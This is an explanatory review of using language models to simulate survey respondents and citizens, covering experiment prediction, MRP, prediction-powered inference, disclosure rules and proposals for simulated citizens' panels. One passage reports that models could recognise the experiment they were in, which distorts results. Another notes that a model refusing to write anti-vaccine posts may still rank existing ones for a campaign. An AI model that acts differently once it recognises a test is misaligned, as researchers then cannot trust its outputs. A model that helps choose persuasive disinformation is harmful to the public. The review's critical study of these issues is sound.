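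GPT-4's training data might have included the results, so the team looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when its training ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90. Memorisation can't explain that, although the training data surely included similar experiments. The version later published in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, has slightly different totals (469 effects and 119,330 participants) and again finds high correlations for the unpublished studies.

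*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by language models and experts for one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the choice of model can determine whether the method works.

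Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be far off in size. In a commentary on the Nature paper, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the effects GPT-4 predicted were around twice as large as the real ones. A council could halve every prediction if it knew that this ratio applied. But the digital twins that Park and colleagues tested exaggerated effects by a factor of about five, so a correction that works for one model and set of experiments may not work for another. A researcher who planned a trial around an effect twice its true size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

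The correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many interventions at once, though they were still comparable to those of pooled experts. Megastudies are closer to what a council would use a simulation for, since it would usually be choosing among several similar versions of one message, which is harder than telling a strong intervention from a weak one.

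Policymakers also need to know who a policy affects most, and simulations are worse at predicting that. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. For example, a charge's main effect might be to reduce driving, and an interaction would be that it does so mostly among low-paid shift workers. Knowing about that interaction might well decide whether the council goes ahead.

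GPT-4 could also help people do harm. Bickley notes that the researchers tested whether it could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank existing ones, which would help a campaign choose the most effective.

### From answers to behaviour

Nearly all of these results concern what people say a few minutes after reading something. They are fair evidence for testing a leaflet but much weaker evidence about who will leave the car at home.

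Experiments on behaviour have given less encouraging results. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. They predicted individuals' answers about as accurately as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but their errors on the treatment effects were roughly 9 points, compared with roughly 4 for the regressions. The models did worst on environmental action.

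Simulation B's problem also appeared here, in real data. A developer without experimental results would naturally choose the prompt that best reproduces known answers, so Li and Ji tried this. The prompt chosen this way included answers from similar respondents. It made the individual answers more realistic but increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of action, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

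Li and Ji trace part of the trouble to the models linking action to belief more closely than people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in the simulated answers of the model they examined in most detail. Telling the model to loosen this link improved the results for some messages and worsened them for others. When Li and Ji rewrote the messages to argue the opposite case, simulated beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but simulated action moved in no consistent direction.

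*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and had official records of who was vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants whose results the researchers held back for the test. Four models trained on other vaccination studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

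GPT-4o, without extra training, estimated 4.2 points. That is the figure in the published article, not the figure for the people in the test, so the estimate may look excellent only because the model memorized the article, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

The researchers then trained the four models on a fifth of each trial, as if it were a pilot study. The models reproduced overall vaccination rates well, but their estimates of treatment effects reflected chance results in the pilot data. In the Swedish pilot, the payment by chance raised vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models trained on that pilot alone estimated an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all five Swedish interventions, those models had a root-mean-square error of 2.3 to 3.0 points. Predicting no effect for every intervention gave an error of 2.3 points.

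That comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Chance variation among the real participants could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, where the trial was smaller and randomised whole villages. So even a perfect model might not have beaten the forecast of no effect. The trials cannot show that the models are useless, but a health ministry would have had no reason to pay to use them. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

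*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a better result for field experiments. GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78 per cent of the published experiments tested, which numbered 276 in one account and 319 in another. Accuracy was lower for studies of gender and for studies outside Western countries, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*. Because the experiments had been published, the model's training data may have included some of the results. The model also chose outcomes from a list, so the test did not measure whether it could predict the size of an effect.

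Models are similarly uneven at reproducing laboratory experiments on business decisions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest version of one model reproduced the conclusions of seven experiments out of nine, and its smallest version only three. Models failed most often on an experiment about how waiting time affects what people buy. That is uncomfortably close to the situation under a congestion charge, where drivers trade money for time.

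Despite these problems, there is a modest practical case for simulation. A researcher with thirty possible messages and money to test five could reasonably let a model help choose the five. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory uses like this from confirmatory ones, which need stronger assumptions about how simulated answers relate to human ones.

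### A model that had never heard of COVID-19

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested how simulated citizens would respond to something new by using GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic. The study had the model answer questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns as a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton and as a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump.

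Each prompt briefly explained that there was a pandemic and named one of 49 issues, such as whether masks should be mandatory. GPT-3 then finished a sentence such as "I believe this is a". The team collected 179,000 endings, and a program scored each by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". If simulated liberals were more favourable than simulated conservatives, and surveys later found the same difference between real ones, the forecast counted as correct. GPT-3's forecasts were correct in 84 per cent of cases.

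Predicting the partisan split over COVID-19 was harder than it looks in hindsight. Kozlowski and colleagues cite psychological research linking conservatism to fear of threat and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, so a political scientist in 2019 could have predicted that conservatives would demand lockdowns.

Still, random guessing would have been right half the time, and the score doesn't measure the size of the gap. The prompts also told GPT-3 that the pandemic was one of the biggest political issues and that there was "a lot of controversy" about the question. The earliest real surveys found relatively little difference between the parties, but they had moved well apart by March 2020. GPT-3 seems to have predicted how Americans would disagree once the subject had become political, rather than their first reaction. That may be the more useful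 forecast for a government planning months ahead, but the government could not use it as a warning that an issue will become controversial, because the prompts already said that it was.

Its mistakes were on questions that governments had to decide. Simulated conservatives were more likely than simulated liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination to board a plane or enter a restaurant. Simulated liberals were more likely to favour keeping schools open, and also more likely to favour moving lessons online.

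### Simulated citizens who affect one another

So far each simulated person has answered alone, but the effects of many policies depend on how people react to one another. When a congestion charge leads some drivers to take the bus, traffic speeds up, and some other people go back to driving. Simulating the final result requires agents that respond to one another.

*LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, tests income tax policies on simulated citizens. One language model acts as a planner and proposes tax rates. Up to a hundred others act as workers, whose incomes and backgrounds match US census statistics. The workers decide how much to work under those rates, the planner adjusts the rates based on the outcome, and the cycle repeats. Each worker's tax therefore depends on what the others do. In one version the workers also vote.

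The planner found tax schedules that made the simulated workers better off than a standard formula from economic theory did, which shows that it can find good rules inside the simulation. Census figures make the starting population realistic. But neither the planner's result nor the census figures are evidence that a real nurse or plumber would change her hours as her simulated counterpart does. Testing that would require comparing the simulation with what happened after an actual tax change.

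Agents that behave as theory predicts call for particular caution, because they may have recognised the experiment. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that two models could identify their experiment 53 per cent of the time. When Zhou's team imposed stricter conditions, including that agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis, many group phenomena reported in earlier simulations did not appear. Language models are also trained on a great deal of economics, so an agent that works less when taxes rise may be repeating a textbook prediction.

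Some studies compare simulated groups with human ones. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recreated three foreign-policy experiments, some on individuals and some on groups. The simulated participants moved in the same direction as the human ones, but how closely they matched varied with the task and with how the groups took advice. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to find treatments worth testing on human groups. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) examines whether models can write realistic discussions among several users, but a simulated town meeting could seem realistic and still end in a different vote from the real town's.

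### What a city pilot would have to record

All these tests compare simulations with theory or with research on people. None of them involved following an official through a decision, so they cannot show whether simulated citizens lead to better policy. A city could test this by publishing its simulated forecast before a road charge began, then comparing it with traffic counts and a poll of residents a year later. It would also need to record what it would have done without the simulation, so that people could tell whether the simulation had changed anything.

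Even such a pilot could not check a forecast that led the council to drop the charge, just as a company never learns whether real customers would have liked an idea it abandoned. Stockholm took the slower course of trying the charge on real drivers and then asking voters, who could have rejected it.

### Two cheap checks

A council that cannot afford a trial can still look for signs that a simulation is unreliable. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, AAAI 2026) proposes two checks that need little or no survey data.

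The first, logical consistency, tests whether a model's answers for separate groups combine as real survey figures must. Ask it to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and women rate it at 4, an average of 5 is impossible. In symbols,

average = *q* × men's rating + (1 − *q*) × women's rating,

where *q* is the share of men and has to be between 0 and 1. A stricter version requires the same *q* for every claim on a topic. If the average is 3 for one claim and 2.2 for another with the same ratings by men and women, *q* is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The "average person" would then come from a population that is half male for one question and nine-tenths male for the next.

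Most models did badly when Neumann and colleagues tested them on divisive subjects such as abortion and immigration. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 met the standard, which required the average to fall between the groups for at least 80 per cent of claims. Only 19 were compatible with a single fixed population.

The second check is agreement with what stakeholders know, meaning the people who will use the results or who understand the subject. They would expect men and women to agree on whether "A circle is round" is a harmful claim, but to differ over claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 0.72 points between men and women on the obvious claims. GPT-4 produced no gap on those claims, but hardly any on abortion either. Where expectations are less clear, the researchers suggest a small human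 survey. By that standard, the newer models mostly understated the differences between men and women on divisive topics. Most studies of silicon samples report exaggerated group differences instead, so users can't assume whether a model will overstate or understate them.

The pass mark for the second check depends on statistical significance, so a model can fail over a small difference. GPT-4.1 failed partly because of a gap of 0.12 points on the obvious claims, which is too small to matter to most users. Fixing a model's results on one check can also worsen its results on the other. After training on 40 claims with human ratings, a version of GPT-3.5 met every expectation about the groups but became less logically consistent.

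Both checks could be adapted to policies. A charge of 10 euros should deter at least as many simulated drivers as a charge of 5, and exempt residents should object less than those who pay. The reversed climate messages in Li and Ji's experiment work on the same principle.

A simulation that fails such tests is not worth paying for, but passing them is weak evidence that it is right. A model that repeated what officials already believed would easily pass the second test. That test can also lead officials to reject an accurate forecast. An official in Stockholm in 2005 could reasonably have expected opposition to the congestion charge to last, and would then have rejected a simulation that correctly predicted the referendum result.

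## Simulations tied to fresh human answers

Inexpensive checks can expose a bad simulation, but measuring its error requires asking real people the same question. Researchers can then use the human answers to set the overall level and a model to fill in where interviews are scarce. Population modelling has its best record when researchers combine the two this way.

### From voter types to state opinion

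In 1972 the political scientists Ronald Weber, Anne Hopkins, Michael Mezey and Frank Munger published "Computer Simulation of State Electorates" in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They divided voters into types, as the 1960 model had done with its 480 types. They took each type's opinions from national surveys and the number of such people in each state from the census. They wanted to support research on whether state laws follow state opinion. That research needed opinion figures for every state, and pollsters had produced few of them.

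Like the Simulmatics model, their simulation could not show that the people of one state were more liberal than similar people next door.

The obvious alternative, called disaggregation, is to sort national survey respondents by state and average each state's answers. This picks up local differences, but any one survey has so few respondents from small states that researchers had to pool years of surveys.

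Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) combines the two approaches. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed it in 1997, and it has four steps:

1. Take a survey that records each respondent's answer, a few traits and the state where they live.
2. Fit a regression that estimates how much each trait and each state shifts the answer. The regression is "multilevel" because it also estimates how widely states usually differ, and it pulls a state with few respondents towards what one would expect of a state like it.
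3. Predict the answer for every combination of traits and state, including combinations that no respondent fits.
4. Weight each prediction by the number of such people in the census, and add up the results for each state.

*Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R* (Kastellec, Lax and Phillips, 2019) provides the code. Its example has 96 demographic types in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC, which makes 4,896 cells. Each cell belongs to one state, unlike the voter types of 1960.

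### Two states and two groups

Suppose that in a national survey, 60 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of non-graduates favour a tax to pay for railways. North is a large state with 400 respondents, and 40 per cent of its adults are graduates. South is a small state with 25 respondents, and 20 per cent of its adults are graduates.

Using the two groups alone, support would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 per cent in North and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 per cent in South. But North's respondents are 5 points more favourable than their education would suggest, and South's are 15 points less favourable. The modeller has to decide how much of each gap to believe. In a simple version of the method, the answer is

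share of the gap to keep = *n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of respondents in the state and *k* is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between states. Yes-or-no answers near an even split have a variance of about 0.25. If states typically differ by 5 points from what their mix of groups predicts, the variance between states is 0.05², or 0.0025, and *k* is 100. North keeps 400/500 of its gap, or 4 points. South keeps 25/125, or 3 points.

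| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from groups alone | 48% | 44% |
| Estimate from the state's own respondents | 53% | 29% |
| MRP estimate | 52% | 41% |

North has enough interviews for its estimate to stay close to what its residents said. South's 29 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so the model gives it little weight. This is sensible across fifty states, because most extreme results from 25 people are partly luck, but it produces large errors for a state that really is extreme. If South's true figure is 29 per cent, the MRP estimate is 12 points too high.

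Good information about states reduces this problem. If earlier elections suggest that South is 10 points less favourable than its mix of groups implies, the model starts at 34 per cent instead of 44 and moves towards 29.

### How well MRP has done

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, compared MRP with disaggregation, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well with plenty of data, but MRP was clearly better with smaller samples and needed only a single large national survey to produce accurate state estimates. Caughey and Warshaw (2019), in *Public Opinion in Subnational Politics*, credited MRP and new sources of data with transforming research on how well states and cities represent their residents.

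Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested MRP on a wider range of opinions and were less optimistic. They found that with surveys of ordinary size, its accuracy varied a great deal from question to question. The method needs substantial differences between states and state characteristics that predict those differences. Gay rights met both conditions, but many other subjects do not. Lax and Phillips responded to these results in *Mister P* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog.

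MRP can also correct for a badly unbalanced sample. *Introduction to MRP* lists this as one of the method's two main uses, along with making estimates for small areas. Before the 2012 presidential election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Gelman polled users of the Xbox games console, 93 per cent of whom were men. After adjustment, their estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts. The sample was so large that it still included thousands of women. The researchers also adjusted for how respondents had voted in 2008, which removed much of the difference between Xbox users and everyone else.

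British general elections have also tested MRP publicly. In 2017 the polling company YouGov used it to project that the Conservatives would lose their majority, when most polls suggested they would keep it. YouGov gave them 302 seats and they won 317. In 2019 it correctly projected a Conservative majority but underestimated the party's total by 26 seats. On 19 June 2024, two weeks before the next election, YouGov's model gave Labour 425 seats, while a rival MRP model from Savanta gave it 516. Labour won 411. The two projections differed by 91 seats, so even a competent team's use of MRP does not guarantee an accurate result.

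MRP cannot remove an error that affects the whole survey. If people who distrust institutions refuse to be interviewed, and the model has no measure of distrust, weighting by age and education will leave the error in place.

*Artificially intelligent opinion polling* uses a language model to read what real people have written on social media and label their characteristics, rather than to answer survey questions itself. MRP with an added bias correction then turns this unrepresentative sample into state estimates. For the 2020 presidential election, these estimates were about as accurate as those of poll aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. The study appeared after the election, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

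### Prediction-powered inference

MRP learns its predictions from the survey at hand, whereas a language model brings predictions it has learned elsewhere. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a way to use such predictions without having to trust them, called prediction-powered inference. The researcher simulates answers for a large number of people and also asks a small random sample of real people. For the real sample, she has both a human answer *y* and a simulated answer *ŷ* from each person. The estimate is

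average *ŷ* for the *N* simulated people + average of (*y* − *ŷ*) for the *n* real people.

Suppose a city wants to know whether residents would pay more tax to keep libraries open on Sundays. It has a model simulate 10,000 residents, and 59 per cent say yes. It also interviews 400 other residents, chosen at random, and has the model simulate the same 400.

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
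|---|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 156 | 32 | 188 |
| Real no | 76 | 136 | 212 |
| Total | 232 | 168 | 400 |

In the sample, 47 per cent of real answers and 58 per cent of simulated answers are yes, an average gap of −11 points. The corrected estimate is 59 − 11 = 48 per cent, which is no longer a majority for Sunday opening.

The standard error is

√( Var(*ŷ*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *ŷ*)/*n* ) = √( 0.242/10,000 + 0.258/400 ),

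or 2.6 points. The 400 human answers on their own would have given an estimate of 47 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 points. The city has simulated 10,000 people and ended up with a slightly less certain answer, even though the model matched 73 per cent of the real respondents.

This is because the estimate 59 + (47 − 58) is the same as 47 + (59 − 58). The 47 comes entirely from real people, and the simulation contributes only a one-point adjustment, because the city as a whole may be slightly more favourable than the 400 people who happened to be interviewed. A model that was 30 points too high for everybody would lead to the same estimate. But a model that often gets individuals wrong adds noise to the adjustment.

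A later version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the expected error. Here the best λ is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 47.5 per cent and lowers the standard error to 2.2 points, about what 512 real interviews would give. The 10,000 simulated residents therefore added about as much precision as 112 more interviews would have.

This gain is limited no matter how many people the city simulates. With the best λ, *n* interviews can be worth at most *n*/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers across individuals. In the library example ρ is 0.48. The average for Columbia's digital twins was 0.20, which would make 100 interviews worth at most 104. Even a correlation of 0.6, far higher than most simulations reach on new questions, would make them worth at most 156.

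### Training or correction

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three survey questions. One asked roughly 8,500 Americans what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours, and the researchers calculated average calories from the answers. The other two, from Pew's panel, asked people how their standard of living compared with their parents' and whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions.

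The researchers simulated respondents in four ways, from a bare demographic description to a model trained on earlier answers to the same survey. Without correction, these methods missed the true average by 35 to 86 per cent across the three questions. Repeating each person's previous diet record, or picking opinion answers at random, gave an error of only 24 per cent. After correction with 100 human answers and the best λ, average errors fell to between 3 and 5 per cent.

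Most of this improvement came from the hundred people. A random sample of 100 already has no systematic bias, so the simulation should be judged by the precision it added. On average, this was equivalent to adding between 1 and 7 respondents per hundred, depending on how the researchers simulated the answers. The best λ averaged 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the method gave the simulated answers little weight. With λ fixed at 1, every kind of simulation made the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone.

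Gligorić, one of the researchers, put the gain at about 15 per cent in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a presentation for the US National Academies. That matches the best result for a single question, which was on diet, but the same simulation method averaged 7 per cent across all three questions. The models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might predict individuals better.

Human answers can also be used to train the model, and Krsteski and colleagues examined how to divide a fixed supply of 1,000 answers between training and correction. A model looks more accurate on people it has already learned from, so using the same answers for both would make the correction too small. On the diet question, the error was smallest when 200 answers went to training and 800 to correction. When 600 or more went to training, the average error rose from about 1.2 to 3.0 per cent, while the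 gain in precision grew only from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. They recommend keeping 60 to 80 per cent of the answers for correction, but warn that the best split will vary. Using every answer for training suits someone who mainly wants a good model for follow-up questions, but it leaves none for correcting the estimate.

Researchers have to weigh these gains against the price of more interviews. Rothschild and colleagues point out that online panels are still fairly cheap. They also expect simulation to be least accurate for the populations most expensive to reach, where savings would help most. Researchers may learn more from the same number of interviews if they choose whom to ask. Gligorić describes a method that concentrates interviews where the model's confidence is lowest.

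### What correction leaves wrong

The method corrects the average without changing the individual simulated answers, so any errors in those answers remain. In Gligorić's example, white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet consumed anywhere from roughly 500 to 2,500 calories a day. A model given only this profile cannot distinguish between them.

A correction can also make the results worse for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet results, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked. It fell from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent for men but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. A single correction suits the average person, and the model had been more accurate for women than for men. Moving every answer by the same amount also cannot shrink the exaggerated gaps between demographic groups that Smith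 (2026) reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Correcting each group separately would deal with this, but a random sample of 100 has only about five members of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population.

The procedure also assumes that the human sample represents the population. If the people who agree to answer differ from those who refuse, the corrected estimate will be biased. The correction applies only to one question at one time. A city that corrects its figure for Sunday opening can't be sure the same correction holds for late opening on Fridays, so it would need to ask people about that too.

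### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

Someone making a silicon sample must choose a model, a prompt wording, how much information to include about each person and a randomness setting. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. He simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He repeated the simulation with 252 defensible combinations of settings.

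Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the configuration. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 with detailed demographics, gave 0.24. Raising only the randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed the correlation to zero.

Some of the apparent error is due to the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half at random, one half's correlation typically differed from the other's by 0.24, and the simulations' typically differed from it by 0.26, so by that standard the simulations did quite well. But the small sample doesn't explain the spread among the simulations, since all 252 were imitating the same people. The settings that most often beat the human halves also gave the model little or no demographic information, so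 there is little reason to call them simulations of those individuals.

Cummins also repeated the test in which Argyle's team gave GPT-3 most of a respondent's answers and asked for the missing one. The original simulation reproduced the pattern of links between answers with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations on 500 of the respondents, and 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58. Argyle's result was above that median, but a published paper could have reported either the lowest or the highest correlation without seeming unusual.

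No setting was consistently best. GPT-3.5 with full information and high randomness came first in the repeat of Argyle's test but did worse than most combinations in the study of 85 people. Newer models had no clear advantage, although Cummins did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

He therefore wants researchers to state in advance what the simulation is for, which human data will test it and what counts as success, preferably in a public registration. He also wants them to report results for all the reasonable settings, and to choose a setting on one part of the human data before testing it on another. His own trial shows why the separate test matters. He used half of the 85 people to pick the setting that came closest to their correlation. It missed by only 0.003 on that half, but by 0.38 on the other. With 500 respondents and Argyle's task, the chosen setting did much better,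 with its score falling only from 0.88 to 0.80.

Prediction-powered inference gives some protection here because, with a fresh random sample, a poor choice of settings makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The best λ for a useless model is close to zero. The protection fails if the researcher tries many settings on the same human answers and publishes the corrected estimate she prefers.

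### What researchers must disclose

AAPOR revised its code in 2026, partly in response to AI. In a summary for members before the vote, the association also proposed ending the code's fixed five-year review cycle (AAPOR, 2026).

AAPOR's revised code requires researchers who publish results to describe how they generated any AI responses, give the number of human responses, and state what the AI did and at which steps people checked its work. However, it lets them answer that this information is unknown or unavailable. A client of a company that keeps its method secret can therefore comply by reporting that the method is unknown, which at least warns readers.

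Rothschild and colleagues, whose task force drafted the AI rules, include a template statement for wholly simulated studies, which reads in part, "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses". A corrected estimate can have a margin of error because it rests on a random sample of real people. The task force mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to calculate uncertainty for mixed samples. It also advises against reporting the number of simulated respondents. In the library example, "10,000 respondents" would suggest far more information than the simulation added.

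A longer, voluntary list covers the model version, prompts, settings, dates and code, and the task force urges journals to require it. These details would let others repeat a simulation. But neither list includes the number of other settings the researchers tried and discarded, which a reader of Cummins would most want to know.

Poll aggregators can help enforce such rules by deciding what to count. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the site leaves simulated results out of its averages. Such exclusions give a company that wants its figures counted a reason to interview people, but also a reason to lie about having done so, as the Wedgewood affair showed.

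Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in their Nature essay *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, consider the replacement of human respondents a real risk and think generative AI is changing every stage of survey work unusually fast. But they also point out that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. Five of the nine authors served on AAPOR's task force, so the essay and the task force's report are not independent opinions.

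The history they appeal to is more reassuring about simulations corrected with fresh interviews than about silicon samples used on their own. Telephones and online panels changed how researchers reached people, and MRP changed what they did with the answers, but in each case a person still answered the question. Those adaptations are therefore little guide to whether polling could survive the use of silicon samples without fresh interviews.

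## Simulated citizens as a source of public values

Pollsters report what people think and leave the decisions to others. Several AI researchers have proposed using predicted opinions to help make decisions, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion or which policies a government should put first. Their proposals differ mainly in how much they leave for real people to do.

### Imitating a citizens' panel

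The most ambitious proposal came from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. In a personal essay, *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) distinguishes fitting an AI system to one user from fitting it to a whole society. A user can adjust an assistant to her own taste, but somebody has to choose the defaults and limits that apply to everyone. OpenAI employees made these choices by writing a content policy, which they often disagreed about. Leike feared that without a better process, commercial incentives would determine the defaults and limits.

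His model is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. He proposes four steps:

1. Collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should answer a politically sensitive request.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
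3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions into one answer.

Leike wants to simulate panels because real ones are slow and expensive. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI company may face millions of questions. A panel could write general principles for a chatbot, but it could not judge every example the company uses in training. A model could give a provisional answer within minutes. Leike estimated that GPT-3.5 produced text at about 1/200 of the cost of a fast typist on the US minimum wage, so a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated discussion.

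He imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press if they object to the answer. This would start a simulated panel discussion about whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join in, and a verdict against ChatGPT could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

The outcome depends heavily on how the fourth step combines the conclusions. The simulated participants could argue until they reach a compromise, or they could vote. Ordinary voting tends to override a minority that cares strongly, so Leike also considers quadratic voting. Each person gets a budget of credits, and the number of credits used is the square of the number of votes cast, so one vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine. A minority can then put many of its credits toward the few issues that matter most to it. Real voters could undermine this by trading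 votes, but a programmer can stop simulated voters from doing so.

Leike says the system should not replace democratic institutions and wants real people involved in every important decision. He also acknowledges several weaknesses. The people recorded in the second step would influence the results far more than anyone else. No human would have made the decisions, so there would be nobody to blame for a bad one. Most of the public would not understand the technology, and language models in 2023 were poor at simulating people who learn something and change their minds.

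The essay's subtitle refers to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a much older and more ambitious proposal. An AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, then act on the wishes that converge. Leike's version aims only at the values people hold now, so someone has to record new discussions when those values change. He considers this a drawback because moral progress can then go no faster than people do. It is also a safeguard, because the operator cannot claim that the public would have come to accept something it still rejects.

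Other researchers have tested parts of such a system.

### Standing in for one member of a group

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to replace individual members of a discussion. The team, at Google DeepMind, argues that a good representative need not write the same words as the person it stands for. What matters is whether the group ends up with an outcome that its members value equally. In simplified form, their measure is

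gap = | expected approval of the outcome with real people − expected approval with representatives |,

taken for whichever decision procedure makes the gap largest. A gap of zero would mean that the substitution made no difference to how much people approved of the result, whatever the procedure.

Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in Britain who met in groups of three to five to discuss questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 participants, then used those models to write critiques for the other 462. Only the critiques were simulated, and the models saw each person's real opinion on the question before writing them.

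One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model produced a similar warning. The smaller one's output endorsed the draft as one that "captures the nuances of the issue well" and left out the participant's objection.

Critiques from untrained models clearly lowered expected approval of the final statement, while critiques from trained models lowered it little or not at all. But another model produced the approval scores, because the participants never saw the new statements. The experiment also used only one decision procedure, although the definition requires the worst case among many.

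When only one person was replaced, even the weakest model made little difference to the final statement, probably because the mediating model tended to disregard unusual critiques. A representative could therefore leave out its person's objection entirely and still pass the test. In that case, passing shows that the person had little influence, not that they were well represented.

Jarrett and colleagues say they trained the representatives for simulation, such as trying out a procedure before using it on people. They do not advocate replacing humans who are accountable for decisions. The work dates from 2023, and current models would probably write better critiques, but that would not fix the test.

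### Predicting choices among 67 proposals

César Hidalgo proposed personal voting agents in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy", partly to let citizens take part in more decisions than they have time for. Voters now have to choose between bundles of policies, so someone who likes one candidate's tax plan and the other's health plan cannot vote for both. An agent could support each plan separately.

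Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested simulated citizens using data from 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation.

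The best model, Llama 2, correctly predicted voters' choices between two proposals 77 per cent of the time, and three others were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models usually beat a rule that assumes every left-wing voter prefers Lula's proposals and every conservative prefers Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule cannot do.

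As with digital twins, a tougher baseline would be to always pick the more popular option, which here is the proposal that more people in the training half preferred. The models may have done little more than that, because the accuracy of the group estimates hardly depended on which personal traits the researchers gave the models.

The group estimates ranked the proposals by how often people chose them. A random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, reproduced the full group's results poorly, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of about 30 per cent. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised R² to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The "population" in this test was the 267 volunteers, so the result is weak evidence of what Brazilians as a whole wanted.

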